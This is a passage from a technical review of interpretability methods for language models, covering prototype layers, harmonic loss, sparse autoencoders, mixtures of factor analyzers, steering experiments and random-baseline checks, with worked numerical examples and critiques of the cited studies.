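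Clustering makes this calculation more reliable. H has a separate block for each prototype, and its only other terms are for prototypes that are active together. Clustering reduces this overlap, which brings H closer to a set of separate blocks that are easier to invert accurately. For the part of H that describes shared use, the condition number, which limits how much errors can grow during inversion, fell from about 62 million without clustering to 456 with the strongest clustering.

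On a TinyStories model, scoring with the stored records was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, a standard approximation that covers the whole network. The faster method kept about 80% of the training sequences that the full prototype calculation had placed in the top 5%. These tests used only five query contexts and compared one approximation with another. None involved removing examples and retraining the model, which Ley and colleagues call an important next step. The calculation also treats the hidden states as fixed, although every training example helped shape the transformer that computes them.

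### Prototypes in place of attention

PRISM leaves the transformer's inner layers unchanged. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, instead use prototypes in place of attention to carry information between tokens. Each layer of their model, ProtoT, has 32 channels, and each channel has one prototype. The channels work in three steps:

- Each earlier token j divides its message v_j among the channels. Its share for channel k, s_jk, comes from a softmax over the dot products of the token's vector with the 32 prototypes.
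- Each channel averages the messages it has received. At position i, the average is c_k = Σ_j β_k^(i−j) s_jk v_j / Σ_j β_k^(i−j) s_jk, where β_k is a learned number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly the channel forgets.
- The current token reads a mixture of the 32 averages, with weights from a second softmax that compares its own vector with the same prototypes.

Suppose β is 0.5, and a token two steps back sent the message 10 with a share of 0.9, while the last token sent 0 with a share of 0.1. The weights are 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the average is about 8.2. Shares of 0.009 and 0.001 would give the same average, because dividing by the total weight cancels out how strong the matches were overall. A channel can therefore hold a full-strength message even if no earlier token matched its prototype well.

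A softmax makes these prototypes compete, as in PIP-Net, so they aren't local units. No training term keeps them near real hidden states, and they aren't projected, so the claim of identity doesn't apply. Ley and colleagues similarly distinguish their own prototypes from the channels in this design.

To name the concepts, Yordanov and colleagues collected the ten text sequences that most strongly activated each prototype when tokens wrote to its channel. They gave GPT-5.1 these sequences and their most active tokens, and had it name the main theme. It also scored how clearly the theme stood out and how many of the sequences it covered. For comparison, they also included a conventional transformer and random sentences.

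| Source of the sequences | Clarity (1–10) | Coverage (1–10) | Number of themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoT prototypes | 6.5 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder, best selection | 5.9 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Attention heads | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Random sentences | 3.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Some themes are convincing, such as negative contractions like "don't" and "couldn't", but others are doubtful. GPT-5.1 gave one prototype the theme of significant risks, problems or stressors, with a coverage of 9 out of 10, but that prototype's sequences include one about a ring that may have inspired Tolkien and another about deaf children's literacy. Even random sentences get a coverage of 4, so a named theme alone is weak evidence that a prototype's sequences have something in common.

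In a more direct test, Yordanov and colleagues blocked all writing to a prototype's channel and measured the relative change in the probability of a word that fitted its theme.

| Word | Largest fall | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| women | 16.6% | −3.1% |
| girls | 10.7% | −2.4% |
| COVID | 22.0% | −4.5% |
| (New) Zealand | 21.5% | −10.0% |
| mental | 2.2% | −0.7% |

The probability of "women" fell from 3.2% to 2.7%, a relative drop of 16.6%, in the sentence that Yordanov and colleagues had used to find the prototype. In the other four sentences, the probability rose twice and fell twice, and the average change was +0.2%. This is weak evidence that the prototype represents women in general.

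The results for COVID are also mixed. Three models trained from different random starts each developed a prototype that responded to the pandemic. In one model, blocking this prototype lowered the probability of "COVID" by 22% in one sentence and raised it by 27% in another. The average in the table looks more consistent because it uses the most negative result among the three models for each sentence. The New Zealand prototype gave the best result, with the probability falling in all four sentences.

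In another experiment, Yordanov and colleagues tested whether prototypes keep predictions stable when the wording changes slightly, for example through a typo or a synonym. They copied the channel shares from the original sentence to the altered one and measured whether the two predictions became more alike. The average relative improvement was close to zero or negative in all seven categories of change, although the average difference between predictions shrank in five. They conclude that the prototypes contribute to stability overall, but the contribution appears small from these figures.

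ProtoT also makes it hard to say which word caused a match. In one sentence about "fall protection systems", reading from one channel peaks at "fall", while writing to it peaks at "protection", so the word a highlight marks depends on which of the two it is based on. After the first layer, each token's vector also contains information from earlier tokens. Since ProtoT doesn't split its logits among the prototypes, a user also can't see how much each prototype contributed to the answer.

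The largest ProtoT had 12 layers and trained on at most 250 million tokens. Its perplexity was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a conventional transformer. (A perplexity of 30 is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 30 equally likely tokens.) In smaller models, ProtoT's perplexity rose from 80.7 to 83.0 when the context doubled to 2,048 tokens, while the conventional transformer's fell slightly. Yordanov and colleagues suspect that the channels are too narrow to carry that much information. They also caution that some prototypes have several meanings and that the labels are approximations.

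### Distances to token vectors

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, replace the dot products that normally give a language model's logits with distances. If d_i is the distance from the hidden state to the vector for token i, that token's probability is

p_i = d_i^(−n) / Σ_j d_j^(−n).

The closest vector always gets the highest probability, so the claim about the decision holds by construction, as in LVQ. The exponent n determines how much higher that probability is. With n = 28, the value used for a language model, a vector 10% further away than the closest one gets about one fourteenth as much probability.

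This rule also gives low confidence for inputs far from every vector, as an RBF network without a bias does. With vectors at 0 and 1 on a line and n = 28, an input at −1,000 gets probabilities of 50.7% and 49.3%.

Ordinary training can always reduce the loss by making the correct logit larger, so the weights may keep growing. If the classifier uses distances instead, the probability reaches 1 when the hidden state equals the correct vector, so that vector can settle at the centre of its class. Baek and colleagues compare the two classifiers on five points from different classes, one of them surrounded by the other four. Only the distance-based classifier could learn the middle point. Part of this advantage arises because their ordinary classifier had no bias, and adding one would also make the middle point learnable.

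The clearest results come from MNIST digits. A single layer working directly on the pixels classified 92.5% of the digits correctly with either distance-based or ordinary weights. Only the distance-based weights looked like the digits they stood for.

Class centres fit language less well. After "San", a hidden state has to give probability to both "Francisco" and "Diego", so it can't coincide with the vector for either. Each vector also represents a token rather than a training example, so there is no stored example to show the user.

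Baek and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 with this method. Its validation loss was 3.146, compared with 3.159 for ordinary training, although the two runs used different learning rates. To test interpretability, they reduced the token vectors to two dimensions and checked whether word pairs such as "jump" and "jumped", and "fasten" and "fastened", formed parallelograms. The parallelograms were more regular than with ordinary training for all 12 types of word pair. This is evidence that the words are arranged in an orderly way, but it doesn't test an explanation of any prediction.

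In *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) tried other distances on GPT, BERT and Qwen-type models. Cosine distance, which turns the regions into cones, gave the best overall results for GPT and BERT. For Qwen, no version struck a satisfactory balance. They also recommend Minkowski distance with an exponent of 2 for language models, but this is the same as ordinary Euclidean distance, so any difference between the two in their results must come from something other than the distance, such as implementation or chance.

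Their measure of interpretability is the share of variation in the hidden states that five directions can capture. A higher share means a simpler arrangement, but not necessarily a more meaningful one. If every hidden state lay on a single line, the score would be perfect, although the model could hardly distinguish one context from another. Miller-Golub and colleagues separately reward models for spreading their hidden states over many directions, which tends to lower the share.

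### Which tests from image networks remain

Researchers have applied only a few of the tests for image networks to these language models.

| Test | PRISM | ProtoT | Harmonic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off prototypes | All together, and selected groups | One at a time | Not run |
| Remove or isolate the words behind a match | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Change the wording but keep the meaning | Not run | Run | Not run |
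| Plant a hidden clue in the training data | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Count the prototypes that guarantee the answer | Not run | Not run | Not needed, because the closest vector decides |
| Ask people to spot wrong answers | Not run | Not run | Not run |

The hidden-clue test would be easy to adapt to text. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of half the bird species, and a text version could add an extra space after each full stop in stories about animals. If PRISM's prototypes for animals then responded less when the extra spaces were missing, the displayed contexts would have hidden part of the reason for the match. PRISM would also suit the counting test, because its logits are an exact sum. One could add prototypes in order of their contribution until the chosen token would beat every rival whatever the remaining terms were, then compare the number of prototypes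 needed with the four in the story example.

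## Dividing a trained language model's activations into regions

PRISM's prototypes have to be part of the model during training. Another approach leaves a trained language model unchanged and fits a second, simpler model that expresses each of its hidden states as a sum of parts that people can try to name. As with ProtoSurE's prototypes, the language model never compares anything with these parts, so researchers have to test whether the parts correspond to something it uses.

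### Sparse autoencoders

The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which computes

z = g(Wᵀx + b), x̂ = Dz + c.

Here x is a hidden state, z lists the activations of the SAE's units, g is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and x̂ is the rebuilt hidden state. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂ while keeping most activations at zero. Each unit adds its own direction, a column of D, to x̂ in proportion to its activation. Researchers usually name a unit after the texts that activate it most.

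An SAE has far more units than the hidden state has coordinates. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 units for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model whose hidden states have 2,304 coordinates. Only 80 to 320 of the units were active at a time. Researchers use so many units because of the superposition hypothesis, which is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

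*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), discusses the smallest case of superposition, two features in one dimension. Suppose feature A adds its value to a number and feature B subtracts its value. If both are rarely active, a 3 almost certainly means that A is 3, and a −3 that B is 3. Two ReLU units, one for positive and one for negative numbers, can then recover both features almost perfectly, while any linear method leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

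### Where the units respond

Like ReLU units, JumpReLU units are active on half-spaces. A JumpReLU unit outputs zero until its weighted sum passes a threshold, and the whole sum after that. If three concepts form clusters at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, any half-line that contains the middle cluster also contains one of the others, so no single unit of either kind can be active on the middle cluster alone.

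A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k = 1 and there are two units, whose inputs are the coordinates x and y. The first unit is active wherever x is positive and larger than y. This region is a wedge, so (2,1) and (200,100) both activate the unit. In more dimensions, the wedge becomes a pyramid without a base, called a hyperpyramid. With a larger k, a unit's region is a union of hyperpyramids, one for each set of units that can be active with it. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all vary along the same number of dimensions.

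They tested this on artificial clusters in 128 dimensions, where each of five concepts varied along a different number of dimensions, from 6 to 126. TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k exceeded the number of dimensions that concept varied along. The simplest concept required k = 8, and a k large enough for the most complex concept would activate far too many units for the simplest. ReLU and JumpReLU could adjust the number of active units to each concept.

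### SpaDE, an autoencoder that measures distances

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both problems. Its units respond according to distance:

z = sparsemax(−λd), where d_i = ‖x − w_i‖².

Each w_i is a prototype among the hidden states, and λ controls how sharply the activations fall with distance. Sparsemax replaces a list of numbers with the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, which usually sets many of them to exactly zero. Suppose the prototypes are at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, λ is 1 and the input is 0.4. The squared distances are 0.16, 0.36 and 6.76, and the activations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A term in the training loss pulls active prototypes towards the data, but SpaDE has no projection step.

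A unit's region is bounded if other prototypes surround it, but unbounded if the unit is at the edge of the data. In the example, an input at −1,000 gives the first unit an activation of 1, the maximum. As with normalised RBF units, maximum activation therefore doesn't mean that the input is close to the prototype.

Hindupur and colleagues used artificial clusters in two dimensions to test how well single units matched a concept. They measured the match with the F1 score, which is 1 if a unit is active for every instance of the concept and for nothing else. For a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others, the best ReLU and JumpReLU units scored at most 0.5, while SpaDE's best unit scored 1. SpaDE also split one of the clusters among several units.

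Its language data came from a two-layer transformer trained on strings from an artificial grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE's best units again scored 1, and of the four SAEs, only SpaDE had units that didn't tend to be active together across parts of speech. These strings are much simpler than ordinary text, where a word's hidden state can reflect its meaning, its grammar and the subject of the conversation at once. Hindupur and colleagues studied only concepts that exclude one another, which suits units that compete for a total activation of 1. They don't present SpaDE as the best SAE for every purpose.

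### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe hidden states with an older statistical model, the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). It treats the hidden states as K overlapping clouds. Each cloud has a centroid μ_k and a few directions, the columns of a matrix W_k, along which its members vary most. The probability that a hidden state x belongs to region k is

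R_k(x) = π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k) / Σ_i π_i N(x | μ_i, C_i), with C_k = W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ.

N is the Gaussian density, π_k is the region's share of all hidden states, and Ψ contains the variances of the remaining noise. Each density is a local unit, but its region is an ellipsoid stretched along the cloud's directions.

For example, suppose two equally common regions have centroids at (1,1) and (6,1) and a noise variance of 1 in each coordinate. The first region has the direction (3,0), so its variance is 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. The second has the direction (0,3), so its variance is 1 horizontally and 10 vertically. The input (4,1) is 3 units from the first centroid and 2 from the second, but it has an 82% probability of belonging to the first region because that region extends towards it. The MFA describes the input as the centroid (1,1) plus an offset of (2.7,0) along the region's direction,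 which leaves 0.3 unexplained.

The probabilities add up to 1, so the formula assigns even a very unusual hidden state to some region. Shafran and colleagues note that the reconstruction error is high in such cases, so a user could check it before trusting the assignment. The individual columns of W_k also aren't unique, because rotating them within the space they span gives an equally good fit. Shafran and colleagues therefore interpret the whole offset instead of each direction on its own.

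They trained 12 MFAs on hidden states from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from Meta. Each MFA had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. They trained each one on 100 million hidden states, starting with k-means centres as its centroids.

In their figures, the largest MFA had a lower reconstruction error than the SAE at two of the four layers and a higher error at the other two, although they write that SAEs were more accurate in every setting. Using only the nearest k-means centre gave an error 1.3 to 1.5 times the MFA's, so the local directions capture real structure.

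### Regions for words and regions for themes

Some regions are narrow and contain activations for a single token. One contains uses of the word "National", and directions within it separate sports leagues from committees and historic registers. Others are broad, such as one for film and television genres. As the number of regions grew, most became narrow in Gemma, but most stayed broad in Llama even at 32,000. Shafran and colleagues suggest that Gemma groups hidden states mainly by token and Llama mainly by meaning.

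A concept often covers several regions, so a single region is often too small to stand for it. Happiness and surprise, for instance, have separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. For each of 670 regions, Shafran and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini whether the three nearest regions shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%.

Parts judged interpretable made up 96% of the total length of an MFA's parts, compared with 29% for SAEs, but the tests differed. For an MFA's offset, people judged whether the hidden state's neighbours shared a concept that distant members of the region lacked, while for an SAE, a language model judged whether each unit's existing description was relevant to the text. An SAE also has many more parts to interpret per hidden state, and poor descriptions may account for some of its low score.

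### Swapping parts of a hidden state

Shafran and colleagues then used two benchmarks to test whether the parts affect what the language model does. RAVEL tests whether a method can find the part of a hidden state that carries one fact. For example, researchers replace part of the hidden state for "Paris" with the corresponding part for "Tokyo". If that part carries only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The other, MCQA, concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

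The first three methods in the table find their parts without labels but use labelled examples to choose which parts to swap. PCA finds the directions along which hidden states vary most. DBM selects from the hidden state's coordinates, and DAS learns new directions for each task. The numbers are accuracies in percent.

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
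| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat DBM, a strong supervised method, on five of the eight tasks, all five from RAVEL. But Shafran and colleagues found that a single factor analyzer, which has no separate regions, matched the MFA on RAVEL, so these wins are not evidence that dividing the hidden states into regions helps.

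On MCQA, the single factor analyzer reached only about 35%. Shafran and colleagues see this as support for regions, but the single analyzer had at most 50 directions, while the MFA had at least 2,500 across its regions. PCA, which also has no regions, came within three points of the MFA on Gemma and beat it on Llama. For all these tests, Shafran and colleagues fitted new MFAs with 25 to 250 regions to the task data, so the results don't directly test the large MFAs.

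### Steering towards a centroid

The steering experiments did use the large MFAs. Shafran and colleagues moved the hidden state part of the way towards a centroid,

x ← (1 − α)x + αμ_k,

and let the model continue the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini scored the text for fluency and for how well it matched the region's description. Each region or SAE unit kept its best result from a range of strengths. The median combined score for MFAs was about twice that for SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, although the earlier Llama layer was an exception. The text was usually somewhat less fluent than with SAEs. Simply telling the model in the prompt to discuss the concept worked better than either method.

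Another comparison suggests that centroids act as locations rather than directions. When Shafran and colleagues added the centroid to the hidden state instead of moving the state towards it, the average score fell from 0.24 to 0.124. For SAE directions, adding scored slightly higher than moving towards them (0.195 against 0.177).

As with PRISM's suppressed prototypes, changing the output by intervening on a region doesn't show that the model normally uses that region. With α = 0.6, only 40% of the original hidden state remains, and the rest comes from the centroid, which is an average of states from texts on the theme. The scores also depend on how well each description fits, and the descriptions of the MFA regions and the SAE units came from different sources.

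### Points and directions

Whether regions or directions better describe a language model's activations depends on how the model arranges concepts. Directions suit properties that can combine in varying amounts, while regions suit alternatives that exclude one another, such as days of the week. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) treats the difference between any two hidden states as a sum of overlapping concept directions.

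*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) instead treats each concept as a cloud of points and examines how context moves a word's hidden state. In the two models shown, words moved by different amounts in different directions, and no single direction dominated. If a context only added a fixed vector, it would have moved every word the same way.

Directions also depend on the point they are measured from. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computed a centroid for each type of token. In GPT-2's last layer, the average of these centroids was 379 from the origin, and a centroid's distance from that average was typically about 0.3 times as large. For example, if the average is at (10,0) and two centroids are at (10,3) and (10,−3), the centroids lie in similar directions from the origin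 (their cosine is 0.83) but in opposite directions from the average.

Many methods combine the two views. A common way to find a concept's direction is to subtract the average hidden state of neutral texts from that of texts about the concept, which gives the vector from the neutral centroid to the concept's centroid. *From Stories to Features* (2026) builds such vectors for 1,036 concepts and reports that they can outperform SAE units at detecting and steering concepts, but that a single vector may describe a concept's region only coarsely.

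Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give the most detailed evidence for an arrangement intermediate between points and directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the hidden states for days, years, temperatures and colours lie along curves and curved surfaces, with similar values close together. When they moved a hidden state gradually from the Wednesday centroid to the Thursday centroid, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

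A short straight step from a point on a curve stays close to the curve, but a longer one can end far from it. If the seven days of the week were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between neighbouring days would be 0.90 from the centre, still close to the circle. The midpoint between days three apart would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from any day. Adding a single SAE direction can take a hidden state off the curve in the same way. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as one reason why steering with single units often fails.

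The circle of days lies in a plane, so a few SAE units could in principle describe all the days together. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama and found that none represented the curves so compactly. Instead, many units covered overlapping parts of each curve. On the curve for calendar years, some units responded to a decade and others to a last digit, so these became active every ten years. A unit defined by a direction can therefore behave like a local unit along the curve, and a label for that unit alone would miss the larger concept.

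To find units that belong together, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model of which units are active at the same time. After accounting for all the other units, it gives a pair a positive coupling if the two tend to be active together and a negative one if they tend not to be. Either sign can indicate a shared concept. For example, units that cover different days belong together but rarely respond to the same word. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of grouping a workaround, because units that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

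### The interpretability illusion

Most of these methods name a unit or region from its top examples, which can produce a wrong name if the examples all come from one source. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described events on particular dates, and in a collection of novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

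To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the hidden states, or randomly chosen sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 33 random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% |
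| 29 random sets | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern was no evidence that a neuron stood for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns in random directions partly to what they call local concepts. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same cluster and share a theme, even if no direction corresponds to that theme. Each source of text also occupied its own part of the space, so the sentences furthest along the same direction came from a different cluster in each source.

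They did find some evidence that directions are meaningful. For 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and words they examined, the word became either steadily more common or steadily less common along the neuron's direction in all four of their text collections. That is far more pairs than chance would produce.

Describing regions avoids part of this problem, because the examples come from the region itself rather than the far end of a direction. But in a space where similar texts lie close together, almost any small region will contain texts with something in common. When Shafran and colleagues asked people and a language model to label MFA regions and directions, the people and the model rarely chose "no pattern". This could be because the regions are meaningful, or because almost any small region has a readable theme.

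### Comparisons with random baselines

Similar problems have appeared in more recent checks of automated scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They used a standard readability score, in which a language model describes a unit and the same or another model uses the description to judge whether marked words are the ones that activate it. In many settings, especially with larger models, units from the random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones.

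The units from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens and, unlike those from trained networks, didn't become more abstract in later layers. A random transformer still receives the same vector each time a word appears, so a unit can detect the word without any learned computation. An MFA might find single-token regions in a random transformer for the same reason, so regions like the one for "National" are weak evidence of what a model has learned.

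The scores can also be unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a language model described one SAE unit five times, each time from different examples. All five descriptions were about formal or technical writing, but the correlation between the activations predicted from them and the real activations ranged from −0.32 to 0.71.

Shi and colleagues grade evidence by the strength of the claim it supports. Reading a feature from a hidden state supports only a weak claim. To explain the model's computation, researchers have to change the feature and measure how the model's behaviour changes. They also need a control, because any large change to a hidden state might affect behaviour.

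*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) inserted concept vectors at different positions in a text and tested whether three models could report the position. As a control, it used random directions of the same length, which led to a correct report in at most 6.7% of trials, far less often than concept vectors did. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), random directions also didn't reproduce the effects of a direction that changes how often a model declines to answer, although the control used only a single run. These controls show that the direction of the change matters, not just its size. The vector for an unrelated concept would be a stricter control, because most random directions may have little effect on any behaviour.

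Even interventions can give misleading scores if researchers search through enough units. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose output directions stayed fixed at random values and compared them with ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. For the same type of SAE, the ordinary version scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on RAVEL, and the version with random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. With tens of thousands of units to choose from, the selection procedure can find a useful combination to swap even when their directions are untrained.

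In another version, the directions could change during training as long as their cosine with their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. This version scored 0.73 on RAVEL, about the same as the ordinary SAE's 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues treat it as another random baseline, but the limit allows more learning than it appears to. A vector within it can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, while two random vectors in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully random version is therefore a clearer comparison. In that comparison, the intervention distinguished trained from random directions, but accuracy at detecting concepts with a single unit did not, since it was 0.70 for both in one setting.

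Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although the rebuilt states explained 71% of the variance. One could test MFAs the same way, using known regions instead of known features. On real hidden states, one could place the centroids at random, train only the local directions, and repeat the swapping and steering experiments to see how much the learned positions of the regions matter.
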